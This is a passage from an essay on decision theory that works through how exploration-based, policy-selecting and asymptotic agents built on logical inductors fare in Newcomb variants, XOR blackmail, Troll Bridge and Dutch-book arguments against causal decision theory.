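If the price were clearly above ε, the sentence would be false and traders could profit by selling it. If the price were clearly below ε, the sentence would be true and they could profit by buying it. The price therefore stays very close to ε, and the agent explores whenever the price falls slightly below ε.

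Let ε be 0.01, and suppose an efficient trader could pick out rounds in which Sₙ is true half the time. It could buy shares worth 50 cents on average for about one cent each, and repeat this without limit. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor in this way, so no efficient program can predict exploration much better than by giving it a probability of 0.01 in every round. Exploration therefore looks like a biased coin toss to such a program, but it is a logical fact, and anyone with enough time to compute Pₙ can find out whether the agent will explore.

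When it explores, the agent takes the action it least expects to take while exploring. With two actions, it therefore explores into each in about 0.5 per cent of rounds. In all other rounds it takes the action with the highest value:

LIEDT: value of a = Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a)

LICDT: value of a = Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a and Sₙ)

Here Aₙ is the agent's action and Uₙ its utility. LIEDT conditions on the action alone. LICDT also conditions on exploring, so it judges an action by what happens when it takes that action at random. This exploration imitates a controlled trial and is supposed to remove any correlation between a deliberate choice and a forecast of that choice. Both agents take their observations into account before choosing.

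### Newcomb's problem with an equally informed predictor

Demski tests the agents on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor uses the agent's own logical inductor. Let q be the inductor's probability that the agent will take only the opaque box. The predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with probability q. The other box contains 1, which the agent gets only if it takes both boxes.

LIEDT learns to take both boxes in every round in which it does not explore. To prove this, note that the inductor has access to its own probabilities, so q is a known number when the agent evaluates its options. Exploration keeps both conditional expectations well defined, and in the long run the inductor estimates them accurately:

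one box: 10q − 1

both boxes: 10q

Two-boxing is better by 1 at every q. Once the errors in the two estimates are small enough, the agent always prefers it. (Demski's own proof drops the factor of 10, which does not affect the ranking.)

The probability q then falls to about 0.005, the rate at which the agent one-boxes through exploration, and two-boxing earns only 0.05 on average. If the agent one-boxed in every round except when exploration led it to two-box, q would be 0.995 and one-boxing would earn 8.95. LICDT also takes both boxes, because q is the same whether or not the agent explores.

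If the predictor knows the action itself, one-boxing is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and two-boxing is worth 0. LIEDT and LICDT then both take one box. Demski concludes that the inductor's self-knowledge enforces ratifiability and that learning from exploration makes LICDT satisfy his law of logical causality.

### XOR blackmail

In Demski's version of XOR blackmail, the disaster has probability 0.01 and costs 2, and the blackmailer demands 1. As before, the letter arrives if the disaster has occurred or the agent will pay, but not both.

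| Response to a letter | No disaster | Disaster | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Letter arrives: −1 | No letter: −2 | −1.01 |
| Refuse | No letter: 0 | Letter arrives: −2 | −0.02 |

Refusing is a much better policy. But LICDT decides after reading the letter, and it learns from rounds in which it received a letter and explored. In those rounds, paying was always accompanied by no disaster and a loss of 1, while refusing was always accompanied by a disaster and a loss of 2. LICDT therefore pays, and so does LIEDT.

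XOR blackmail is supposed to be a case where CDT does better than EDT, but LICDT fails in it. The letter depends on both the agent's response and the disaster, so random exploration cannot remove the correlation between them. If the agent looked at all rounds, including those without letters, it would find that disasters are equally common under either response.

### Refusing because one expects to pay

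Demski later found that such agents can refuse the blackmailer after all, though for what he calls "an absolutely terrible reason". The explanation depends on replacing the exploration sentence with a *probabilistic chicken rule*, under which an agent that gives an action a probability above 1 − ε takes a different action. The chicken rule applies the same idea to proofs rather than to the agent's confidence.

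Let ε again be 0.01, but suppose the disaster occurs only once in a million rounds. Suppose also that the agent would pay in at least one round in a hundred. In a million rounds, about 10,000 letters arrive because the agent will pay, and about one arrives because of a disaster. An agent that sees a letter learns to be more than 99.99 per cent sure that it will pay. The chicken rule then makes it refuse, which contradicts the assumption that it pays so often.

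The agent's confidence can stay at the limit of 99 per cent only if it would pay in about 99 rounds in a million. It then receives about 100 letters and pays after 99 of them. In nearly all other rounds, the blackmailer finds that the agent would refuse and sends nothing. The agent loses a total of about 101 over a million rounds, compared with about a million for an agent that always pays and 2 for one that always refuses. This result is fairly good, but the agent refuses because it is too confident that it will pay.

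The same rule makes the agent do badly in *transparent Newcomb*, where it can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full, so every agent that sees a full box does take it alone. If this happened infinitely often, the agent's confidence that it would one-box on seeing a full box would approach 1, but the chicken rule doesn't allow its confidence to stay above 0.99. The agent therefore sees only finitely many full boxes and then empty ones forever, because each time the predictor finds that the chicken rule would have made it take both.

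In the blackmail case, the occasional disaster letter gives the agent instances of refusal that it can count, so its confidence can settle at 99 per cent. In Transparent Newcomb, the agent never sees a full box and then two-boxes, so it has no such instances to count. Demski thinks other ways of exploring do only slightly better when a perfect predictor's behaviour depends on how the agent would respond to a particular observation.

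### Fair problems and a conjecture

LIEDT and LICDT can diverge when an action's payoff depends on whether the agent takes it deliberately or as exploration. Suppose an action yields 10 when taken deliberately but 2 when taken as exploration, and the alternative always yields 5. An LIEDT agent that already favours the first action values it at about 9.96 and keeps taking it. An LICDT agent estimates the action's value only from exploration, so it values the action at 2 and takes the alternative.

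Demski excludes such cases because they would let an environment punish one decision theory selectively. He calls a problem *fair* if two conditions hold in the long run:

- Any two agents whose action probabilities approach the same values also get the same expected utility from each action.
- An action's expected utility is the same whether the agent explores or chooses it deliberately.

A fair problem is *continuous* if small changes in the long-run action probabilities change the expected utilities only slightly. Such a problem has at least one equilibrium, a set of action probabilities that the agent has no reason to change given the utilities they produce. LICDT and LIEDT have the same equilibria, and an agent of either kind that settles down does so at one of them. But either agent might never settle, and the two might settle at different equilibria. In Skyrms's Nice Demon problem,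 a demon rewards the agent for doing what the demon predicted, and taking any one act with certainty is an equilibrium.

The conjecture concerns the narrower class of *deterministically fair* problems, in which the utility in round n depends only on the action taken and on the probabilities that the agent's own inductor gives to its actions in that round. Newcomb's problem with the shared inductor is an example. Demski conjectures that in every continuous problem in this class, LICDT and LIEDT can converge to the same mixed strategies if one allows any choice of logical inductor. This does not imply that the two agents agree when they use the same inductor.

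Demski could not prove the conjecture, although he thought a proof might not be hard. He proved agreement only where each action has a fixed utility and no two actions have the same utility. Both agents then learn the right ranking by exploring, and they take the best action whenever they do not explore. He was also dissatisfied with the definitions, because they measure an agent's action probabilities with the same inductor whose performance is being assessed.

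### Agent Simulates Predictor

Even if LICDT and LIEDT agree, they can both do badly. In *Agent Simulates Predictor*, the predictor has less computing power than the agent, so the agent can work out the forecast before choosing. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018) describes a version in which the predictor uses the agent's inductor one stage earlier. Let r be Pₙ₋₁(Aₙ = one box). The payoffs are

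one box: $1,000,000 · r

both boxes: $1,000,000 · r + $1,000

The predictor can foresee that an agent will nearly always take one box, but it can't foresee in which rounds the agent will explore. An agent that starts out one-boxing therefore finds that it earns an extra $1,000 when it explores by taking both boxes, without losing any money from the opaque box. It learns to take both, and the predictor learns to expect this. With ε at 0.01, r ends up at about 0.005 and two-boxing pays $6,000, whereas one-boxing would have paid $995,000 at an r of 0.995.

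A causal decision theorist would accept this result, because the agent already knows how much is in the box when it chooses. But if an agent calculates for as long as it can before choosing, a weaker predictor cannot foresee it one-boxing. If the agent instead commits to one-boxing early enough, the predictor has time to work this out and fill the box.

### Choosing a policy early

*Predictable exploration* is meant to teach an agent what happens when others can foresee its choice. The post *Predictable Exploration* (2017) starts with the simplest method, exploring in a pattern that everyone can predict, and identifies two problems with it. If the agent can also predict the pattern, it again gives some actions a probability close to zero and has no reliable expectations for them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that explores by predictably cooperating invites the other player to defect,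 so it learns to defect as well.

The agent can address the second problem by exploring whole policies. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the probability it assigns to the other player cooperating. This gives the other player an incentive to cooperate, and two NicerBots push each other towards cooperation. However, LIEDT and LICDT would still defect against NicerBot, and a sophisticated opponent might also defect, hoping to teach the agent a more generous policy.

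To address the first problem, the agent can choose its policy at an early stage of the inductor, when exploration still looks random, and carry it out at a later stage. Demski develops this method in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent runs the inductor to stage f(n), for example log n, and selects a policy that takes the prices at stage n as its input.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, if the predictor runs long enough to work out which policy the agent selected, the box is full when the agent explores a one-boxing policy, so the agent learns to select that policy. If the predictor requires only a 95 per cent probability of one-boxing, the agent can select a policy that one-boxes with a probability just above that. The agent also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, because it compares policies at an early stage, before it has received a letter, when the average loss is 1.01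 for paying and 0.02 for refusing.

Demski himself calls policy selection "just a dirty trick", because its success depends on f. If f grows too quickly, the agent already knows the forecast when it selects a policy, and if f grows too slowly, the agent may take a very long time to form sensible beliefs. The commenter Martín Soto argued that no general rule can remove this trade-off, because finding one would require already knowing which information the agent should use.

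According to a comment under *Predictable Exploration*, proof-based agents probably cannot use the same method. An early stage of an inductor can learn to trust a predictor that uses a stronger logic. A proof-based agent would have to stop searching early enough for the predictor to foresee its choice, yet search long enough to prove the predictor reliable, and no length of search is likely to satisfy both conditions.

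### Early exploration with later knowledge

An agent can instead use *early exploration*, where it explores early and chooses an action, rather than a policy, at the later stage. This works if the predictor runs long enough to see whether the agent will explore. But *An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018) points out that by the time the agent chooses, it can also tell that it is not exploring. It therefore assigns negligible probability to the actions it will reject, and the original problem returns.

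The agent in *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* avoids this problem by keeping its early expectations for any action that now looks very unlikely. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the early expectation of two-boxing is about $1,000, because the predictor foresees the exploration. One-boxing is worth about $1,000,000, so the agent takes one box.

The old expectations leave out whatever the agent has learned since. Suppose two-boxing pays an extra $1,000,000 if a sentence X is true. The early stage and the predictor can do no better than assign X a probability of one half, but the agent knows whether X is true when it chooses. The agent should take both boxes exactly when X is true. If it follows this policy, the predictor assigns one-boxing a probability of one half.

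Now suppose X is false. One-boxing is worth $500,000, but the early expectation of two-boxing averages the two possibilities for X:

½ × $1,001,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $501,000

Two-boxing looks better by $1,000, which contradicts the assumption that the agent one-boxes when X is false. Using the early expectation given the actual value of X fixes this. If X is false, two-boxing is worth $1,000, so the agent takes one box. If X is true, two-boxing is worth $1,501,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000, so the agent takes both.

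This example is easy because X is independent of whether the early agent explores into one box or both. For facts that are correlated with the action, the post proposes adding artificial randomness until the correlation disappears. According to a later note, this extension has major flaws, and its results depend heavily on which facts are included. The modeller also has to supply a suitable early stage.

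A commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals* called exploration a hack and thought an agent should make do with the uncertainty it naturally has before it finishes thinking.

### Asymptotic decision theory

*Asymptotic decision theory* (ADT) evaluates actions without exploration. The agent begins with a finite list of models of its environment, called *embedders*. Each takes a program as input and returns the payoff that would result if that program made the decision. As *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* explains, the agent then proceeds in three steps:

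1. It inserts itself into each embedder and rejects those that do not reproduce the payoffs it actually expects. This step is the *reality filter*.
2. Among the remaining embedders, it selects the one that promises the most to an agent that optimises for it.
3. It takes the action that is best according to that embedder.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the correct embedder puts "always take one box" in place of the agent everywhere, including in the predictor's forecast. It returns $1,000,000 for that program and about $1,000 for "always take both". If the agent learns to use this embedder, it takes one box. If another embedder keeps predicting a higher payoff than the agent receives, the reality filter eventually rejects it.

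The optimism in the second step requires a finite list of models. Otherwise, the list could contain a model in which a button gives one electric shock and rewards the agent forever after, another in which it gives two shocks first, and so on. However many shocks the agent got, some model would still predict that the next press would start the rewards.

There is also an "evil" problem in which a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes the ADT agent will not take. One of the boxes is shiny and worth $10 to the agent in itself. If the agent takes the shiny box with probability p, the programs that always take one particular box earn on average

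plain box: $1,000 · p

shiny box: $10 + $1,000 · (1 − p)

The agent is indifferent when p is 0.505, and each program then earns $505. (The post gives $502.50, which does not solve the equation.) The agent itself never finds the $1,000 and averages about $5. The post offers the case as a counterexample to an earlier theorem that ADT does at least as well as every strategy on its list. A commenter replied that the theorem concerns an agent defined by a limit, which the predictor may be unable to compute, so the original proof might be sound.

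*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) finds another failure in the game of chicken against an identical agent. If an embedder changes only the agent's own move, driving straight looks best, because the opponent will probably swerve. If it changes both moves together, swerving looks best. Both embedders pass the reality filter, because they give the same result when the whole agent is inserted. The agent switches unpredictably between them, so it sometimes crashes into its copy.

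The proposed repair adds a second filter, which applies to any embedder the agent has a non-negligible probability of using. It requires the payoff from inserting an action (a causal quantity) to match the expected payoff given that the agent takes that action (an evidential one). If the true environment passes both filters and the agent gets good enough feedback about its payoffs, its average loss compared with optimising for the true environment falls to zero. The guarantee thus assumes that CDT and EDT agree. It also requires the true environment to be on the finite list, and the post gives no general way to ensure that this environment passes the filters.

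### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised a problem that targets the mechanism that keeps an agent's expectations well defined. In *Troll Bridge*, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, such as unsound logic or random exploration. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* sets the payoffs for an exploring agent at 5 for staying, 10 for crossing deliberately and 0 for crossing as exploration.

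With ε at 0.01, an agent that crosses in every round except when it explores into staying earns about 9.9 on average. One that crosses only as exploration earns about 5. An agent may even begin with accurate expectations and cross successfully for a long time. But in a sufficiently late round, it can reason as follows about the sentence "if I cross, I get 0":

1. Suppose that the agent has a proof of this sentence. It also knows that it gets 5 for staying.
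2. The agent's expectations respect such proofs closely enough that it would not choose to cross. If it crosses, it must be exploring.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
4. The agent can verify steps 1 to 3, so it proves that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is provable.

The agent finds the proof and stops crossing. From then on it crosses only when it explores, and each explosion is consistent with what it has proved. Early policy selection does not help, because the early stage also eventually finds the proof as long as f keeps growing.

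Troll Bridge is not a fair problem in Demski's sense, because the payoff depends on whether the agent explores. A learner that doesn't use logic can also go wrong, since every exploratory crossing ends in an explosion. But if it starts with a high enough expectation of success, it crosses deliberately and keeps crossing. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) identifies a real Troll Bridge by whether the agent's refusal to cross depends on its initial beliefs. Refusing because of a high initial probability that logic is unsound would be reasonable, but the Löbian proof prevents the agent from crossing whatever it initially believes.

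The size of the possible loss does not matter either. In another version, crossing safely has a utility of 10 and staying has a utility of 0. The agent refuses to cross even if the explosion would reduce its utility by only a millionth, because it has proved that the explosion will happen if it crosses.

One reader thought that refusing to cross is sane for an agent that will cross only if it can prove that crossing is a good idea. To cross, such an agent would have to prove its own logic consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out what a move would lead to before judging it insane. If the player starts by assuming that only a lunatic would make the move, the move looks bad only because the player avoids it.

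The problem is difficult for designers because the troll exploits the same chicken rule or exploration that protects an agent from spurious proofs.

### Whether a proof must change the agent's beliefs

Step 2 assumes that a proof the agent has determines its expectations. In a comment on Demski's sketch, Paul Christiano questioned this with the example of a trader that starts with 90 per cent of the market's wealth and trades to make the agent cross. Demski answered that if prices jump to 1 as soon as a sentence has a proof, the trader loses its money once proofs that crossing is bad start to appear.

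*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) examines whether the same holds for the original logical inductor, which limits each trader's bets by what it could lose. A trader that buys a proved sentence cannot lose, so it can buy as many shares as it can name. Even a poor trader can then outbid a rich one, and the agent comes to believe whatever it proves. The post infers that the original inductor can also fail at the bridge. This also leaves a gap in the argument that the wealthy trader in the 5-and-10 problem can keep the agent on the $5, because a proof that the $10 bill pays $10 would let a poorer trader outbid it.

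The post's remedy is to limit the number of shares a trader can buy in one round, even when the trader cannot lose. With payoffs of 1 for a successful crossing, ½ for staying and 0 for an explosion, an "enforcer" trader buys shares in a successful crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents. It pays only if the agent crosses, and nearly every crossing is deliberate, so most of the shares it pays for return $1. With enough initial wealth, the enforcer can keep the expected payoff of crossing above 0.505. The agent therefore crosses, and would keep crossing even if it saw a proof that the bridge would explode. Step 2 of the Löbian argument then fails, so the argument never produces that proof.

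This modified market is not strictly a logical inductor, because a trader whose bets grow rapidly could exploit it, though the post claims that the theorems in *Logical Induction* still hold. The argument relies on an unproved claim that the enforcer will probably never run out of money, and on the market learning about successes and explosions without bias. According to the post, the construction is "horribly hacky" and a proper solution will probably not need exploration.

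## Counterfactual beliefs that experience or bets can correct

A logical inductor's prices improve because traders who can keep profiting from a mistake eventually remove it. Demski proposes a similar standard for an agent's beliefs about what each of its actions would bring about. He thinks progress on logical counterfactuals has been slow partly because people have strong intuitions about particular examples but few properties they can state mathematically. He offers two tests.

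One requirement on counterfactual beliefs is that supposing something true must give back what is actually true. Supposing that 2 + 2 = 3 may give you a strange alternative mathematics, but supposing that 2 + 2 = 4 should give you ordinary mathematics. Likewise, an agent that fully understands its problem must expect the action it really takes to have its real consequences. In symbols, if P(a) = 1, then P(X | do(a)) = P(X) for every event X.

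It is less clear how to apply this to an agent that is still learning. One could treat a Bayesian agent's prior as the truth about its problem, but an agent can do well on average over its prior and still do badly in its actual situation, and a logical inductor has no such prior. Demski therefore adds the requirement that no efficient method can systematically correct the agent's counterfactuals. If the agent meets similar situations repeatedly, the outcome it predicts for the action it takes must not keep differing from the actual outcome. An agent can pass this test without ever opening the scary doors, because it then has no experience that contradicts its beliefs about them.

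### An opponent who sees the coin

Suppose the agent plays matching pennies for a prize of 1 against an opponent who sees the agent's coin before placing his own. The agent always gets 0. Sam Eisenstat has a formal framework in which the modeller can specify counterfactual payoffs freely, and the most direct way to describe the game there is that the side the agent did not play would have won. If q is the agent's probability of playing heads, CDT then gives the two sides these values:

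heads: 1 − q

tails: q

The agent prefers whichever side it thinks it is less likely to play, so q settles at 1/2 and each side appears to be worth 1/2. The agent receives 0 in every round, so anyone could correct its expectation by replacing 1/2 with 0.

Now let the agent sit out for a sure 1/4. A CDT agent refuses and plays. Over 1,000 rounds it expects to win 500, wins nothing and passes up 250. An EDT agent expects 0 from either side of the coin and sits out. (Demski's text names EDT as the theory that refuses the 1/4, but this must be a slip, since he has just explained that EDT expects 0.)

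Eisenstat considers such environments unfair, because each action's payoff depends on which action the agent actually takes, and no agent could do well. Demski instead blames the counterfactuals, because if the opponent can see your move, you get 0 whatever you do, so it is wrong to believe that the other side would have won. On Eisenstat's view we can excuse the agent's poor result, but on Demski's a designer should build agents that cannot end up with such beliefs.

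The option of sitting out supports Demski's position, since an agent with better beliefs earns 1/4 a round. Ordinary physical causation also supports it. The opponent places his coin after seeing the agent's, so the agent's move causes his. A CDT agent with the usual causal graph would therefore not hold the opponent's move fixed, and would value both sides at 0. CDT and EDT disagree only if the opponent predicts the move in advance, as Death does in Death in Damascus.

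### Betting before and during a choice

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a net loss to one side (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dutch Book Arguments*). For example, someone who pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't, loses 20 cents whatever the weather.

Demski at first only suspected that one could build a Dutch book against a CDT agent whose causal expectations differ from its conditional ones. In a later post, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, he gives an example using Death in Damascus. Death foresees where the agent will go, and the CDT agent goes to each city with probability one half. A bookmaker offers it two deals:

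- While choosing a city, the agent may pay 1 for a bet that returns 3 if it survives. It evaluates the bet causally, with an even chance of survival, so the bet has an expected gain of 0.5.
- Immediately after choosing, before it observes anything else, the agent may receive 0.5 and owe 3 if it survives. It now conditions on its choice and is sure it will die, so the 0.5 looks free.

| | Agent survives | Agent dies |
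|---|---|---|
| Bet while choosing | +2 | −1 |
| Deal after choosing | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Foreseeing the later deal does not protect the agent, because the bookmaker offers it whether or not the agent took the earlier bet. Reasoning causally, the agent expects to lose 1 on average from the later deal alone but only 0.5 from both together, so it still takes the earlier bet.

Alex Appel objected that adding a bet can change what the agent does. He used the case of the two paths and the cosmic ray, with the left path worth 0, the right −10 and damage −1,000. The right path then has a causal expectation of −10 and a conditional expectation of about −1,010. To exploit the difference, a bookmaker might charge 1 for a bet that pays 12 if the agent goes right undamaged. With the bet, going right is worth +1 to an undamaged agent, so it is no longer evidence of damage and the difference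 disappears. Demski replied that the bookmaker could sell a small bet before the choice and buy it back during the choice.

### The revised argument

Demski later turned that order of bets into a general argument. Let *c* be the causal expectation E(U | do(a)) and *e* the conditional expectation E(U | a), and suppose that *c* is higher. (If it is lower, the bookmaker reverses the signs.)

1. Before the choice, the bookmaker offers a certificate for a price of 2d. It pays c − U if the agent does *a* and is void otherwise. The agent is not yet intervening on anything, so it uses conditional expectations and values the certificate at P(a) · (c − e). This is positive, so the agent buys if d is small enough.
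2. As part of the choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the certificate back for d. When the agent considers doing *a*, it expects U to be *c*, so the certificate seems to be worth c − c = 0. When it considers any other action, the certificate is void. It therefore sells whatever it does and has lost d.

In Death in Damascus, if survival is worth 10, *c* is 5 and *e* is 0 for either city, so the agent values the certificate at ½ × 5 = 2.5 beforehand. If *d* is 1, the agent buys the certificate for 2 and sells it for 1.

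The bookmaker needs to know only *c*, *e* and P(a), which the agent also knows, and doesn't have to foresee the agent's choice. The agent observes nothing new between the two offers. One might object that an agent considering an action has in effect learned that it will take it, and may revise the certificate's value. Demski answers that considering an action is not learning that one will take it. Even if it were, an agent that will want to sell the certificate regardless of what it learns should not have bought it.

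The argument assumes that P(a) is above zero just before the choice. It also assumes that the bets do not change the probabilities of the actions, and that the agent expects no side effects from buying the certificate. Demski points out that Dutch book arguments usually treat bets as independent of everything else in this way.

The agent must also fail to foresee the sale, or it would expect to lose d by buying and would refuse. The bookmaker can get around this with the trick from the earlier version, which is to let the agent take d and owe whatever the certificate pays, even if it doesn't hold one. The agent will accept that deal whether or not it buys the certificate, so buying looks worthwhile again.

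A commenter raised a harder case, in which *a* has positive probability only because the agent is forced to explore. The certificate is worth something only in rounds where the agent explores into *a*, but the agent sells it only as part of the action it deliberately chooses, so it keeps the certificate whenever it has value. Demski concedes that this agent avoids the loss. But he holds that a decision theory should also advise agents who do not always follow it, and CDT's advice would still be to sell. Causal decision theorists also expect a decision theory to advise such agents when they use the smoking lesion against EDT.

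Demski takes the argument to show only that causal and conditional expectations should agree, not to favour EDT. He thinks a CDT agent can keep them equal and still cross the Troll Bridge, while an agent that uses conditional expectations directly cannot. The argument applies to logical counterfactuals as well as physical ones. A theory that one-boxes on logical grounds must therefore either take both boxes when the predictor knows less about the agent's choice than the agent does, or lose money to the bookmaker.

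### Buying one of two boxes

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a simpler way to profit from a CDT agent. In their *Adversarial Offer*, a seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not take. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. Whichever box he buys, it contains the money with probability 0.25, so on average he gains

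0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT recommends buying nothing. Under CDT, the buyer holds the contents fixed. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is full with probability one half or more, and buying it has a causal expectation of at least

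0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

A CDT agent therefore buys a box. After paying, he conditions on his choice and agrees with the seller that the box is worth only 75 cents.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this average loss into a certain one by adding an earlier offer. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. On Monday a CDT agent knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and treats that purchase like any other future event, so he expects to lose $0.25. He pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. An agent that used EDT on Monday but knew it would use CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

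Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, warns against judging theories by their returns. He describes a problem with successive choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. He also holds that for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average than the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that someone can always reward agents merely for using a particular theory. But they object that the buyer gives up money when he could have walked away with no loss.

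A causal decision theorist can also reply that an agent's view of a choice may reasonably change over time. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay to commit itself to one-boxing before the scan but not after it, because only the earlier commitment would influence what is in the box. But the seller has already made her prediction by Monday, so no similar change in influence occurs between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer's view changes only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

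Oesterheld and Conitzer consider having CDT choose a whole policy on Monday. "Buy nothing" is better than "pay to cancel" whatever the seller predicted, so the buyer avoids the certain loss. But he still buys a box when the sale is the only decision. It is also unclear when the policy should begin. If an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, is scanned on Friday and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday, a policy chosen on Thursday would have it take one box. Without the peppermint decision, it might take both.

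The buyer could also treat risk or uncertainty differently. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that in related cases CDT rejects the safe option only if the agent is assumed to be risk-neutral. In the Adversarial Offer, a sufficiently cautious buyer would refuse what he sees as an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1. But the seller can raise the prize to just under $4 and still profit, so the buyer would have to be very cautious to refuse every such offer. He could instead use several probability distributions and judge each purchase by the one that makes it look worst. He would then decline both boxes but still two-box in Newcomb's problem.

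The Sleeping Beauty problem provides another Dutch book against CDT. Experimenters wake a sleeper once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot remember an earlier waking. On waking, "thirders" give heads a probability of 1/3 and "halfers" 1/2. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) adds an argument against thirders to an earlier one against halfers, so both groups are vulnerable if they use CDT. The paper suggests that this happens because CDT lets outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence its decision. One such outcome is winning at matching pennies against an opponent who sees the coin.

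### Whether the buyer should toss a coin

The buyer seems able to protect himself by tossing a fair coin. If the seller foresees neither the toss nor its result, and fills one box, he finds the $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. To profit, she therefore has to predict his choice at least slightly better than chance. If she is right 51 per cent of the time, she can offer a prize of $2.02. CDT still values one of the boxes at least a cent above its price, but she pays out only about 99 cents on average for each $1 box she sells.

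People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly played 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. Also, if following CDT required unpredictability, a deterministic program could not follow it when the seller has the program's code.

Even if a coin is available, standard CDT gives the buyer no reason to toss it. As with the merchant's coin in Damascus, tossing is never worth more than the better option. If the buyer is indifferent, he may break the tie by always taking box 1, which obeys CDT but lets the seller predict him. If one box always contains an extra cent, he may not even be indifferent.

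Ratifiability does give him a reason. If he knows he will buy one box, he would rather have the other, and if he knows he will buy nothing, he expects both to be full. Tossing the fair coin is therefore the only ratifiable choice, provided the seller cannot foresee how it lands. But she may still foresee the toss and leave both boxes empty. In that case, if he knows he will toss the coin, he would rather buy nothing, so no option is ratifiable.

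That does not guarantee her a sale to a standard CDT buyer, who may think she expects him to toss and has left both boxes empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore also let her watch him and empty the boxes if she sees a toss. Tossing now causes a loss of about $1, so he never tosses. He then faces the original choice and buys one box.

Some readers thought it unfair to punish an agent for how it decides. A co-author replied in an online discussion that when an agent can randomise, it is choosing the probabilities themselves, so a predictor may respond to them. But he conceded that the argument against ratifiability fails if the predictor sees only a limited number of draws from the agent's mixture. The payoffs then change continuously with the mixture, so some mixture is always ratifiable. Randomising is therefore a good defence for ratifiability against a seller who can only sample, but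 not against one who detects the coin toss itself.

### Agents that would not replace themselves

Demski finds further support for agreement between causal and conditional expectations in *tiling* results, which give conditions under which an agent does not want to replace itself with another. Under Eisenstat's result for logical inductors, the agent will not prefer another algorithm's sequence of actions to its own. The result assumes that the agent learns to expect the same utility from "whatever I select" as from the particular action it does select. The CDT agent in matching pennies violates this assumption, because it expects 1/2 from heads and 1/2 from tails but 0 from whatever it selects.

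An agent that could predict its own action would satisfy the assumption. No designer can guarantee that it will be able to, since someone might offer a reward that shrinks as the agent becomes more confident of the action it takes. But the designer can make each action's causal expectation equal its conditional expectation. If one action is then clearly best, the agent can predict that it will take that action. Otherwise, all the actions it might take have nearly the same value, so their average does too. This equality is sufficient for the assumption but not necessary, since the differences between causal and conditional expectations could also cancel out.

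Eisenstat's agent may still want to modify itself, because it might envy what another agent would have done in other circumstances. Alex Appel's result on self-modification starts from a similar assumption, but Demski calls the result very preliminary.

### The collapse lemma

Gibbard and Harper proved a related result in 1978. Their version of CDT uses the probability of a counterfactual, a □→ s, which means "if I did *a*, *s* would result". Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, distinguishes three quantities:

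- P(s | a), which EDT uses
- P(a □→ s), which CDT uses
- P(a □→ s | a), the probability the agent would give the counterfactual after learning that it did *a*

By the collapse lemma, P(a □→ s | a) always equals P(s | a). The proof uses the principle that if *a* is true, then a □→ s is true exactly when *s* is. This is Demski's requirement that supposing what is true must return what is true. It follows that

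P(a □→ s | a) = P((a □→ s) and a) / P(a) = P(s and a) / P(a) = P(s | a)

In Murder Lesion with Joyce's numbers, the assassin initially gives a probability of 70 per cent to the claim that he would hit the tyrant if he shot. Conditional on his shooting, this probability falls to 25 per cent, which is also the conditional probability of a hit. Egan used such cases to argue that agents should choose by the causal beliefs they expect to have after acting, but he also accepted two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The lemma shows that Egan's rule always agrees with EDT, which makes the rule hard to combine with two-boxing.

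The original axioms imply that for any coin you leave in your pocket, either it would have landed heads if tossed or it would have landed tails. David Lewis found this implausible for a fair coin, and used counterfactuals about chances instead, such as "if I tossed it, heads would have a chance of one half". Fusco proves that the collapse recurs in Lewis's version.

A causal decision theorist can accept the lemma and conclude that Egan's argument only restates the case for EDT. Fusco prefers to deny that an agent should update counterfactuals about chances by conditioning on its own act. Learning that it might rain should raise the probability of rain above zero, but conditioning cannot do this for someone who gave it probability zero. She suggests that counterfactuals about chances also need their own update rule, under which an agent that has done *a* would adopt the chances it had expected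 *a* to bring about.

This rule would block Demski's bets in Death in Damascus. After choosing a city, the agent would still give itself an even chance of survival, so it would refuse the later bet, which gives it 0.5 but makes it owe 3 if it survives. But it would already have paid 1 for the earlier bet. If Death always foresees its choice, it would lose that 1 every time, and experience could then correct its beliefs.

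### Actions that are never taken

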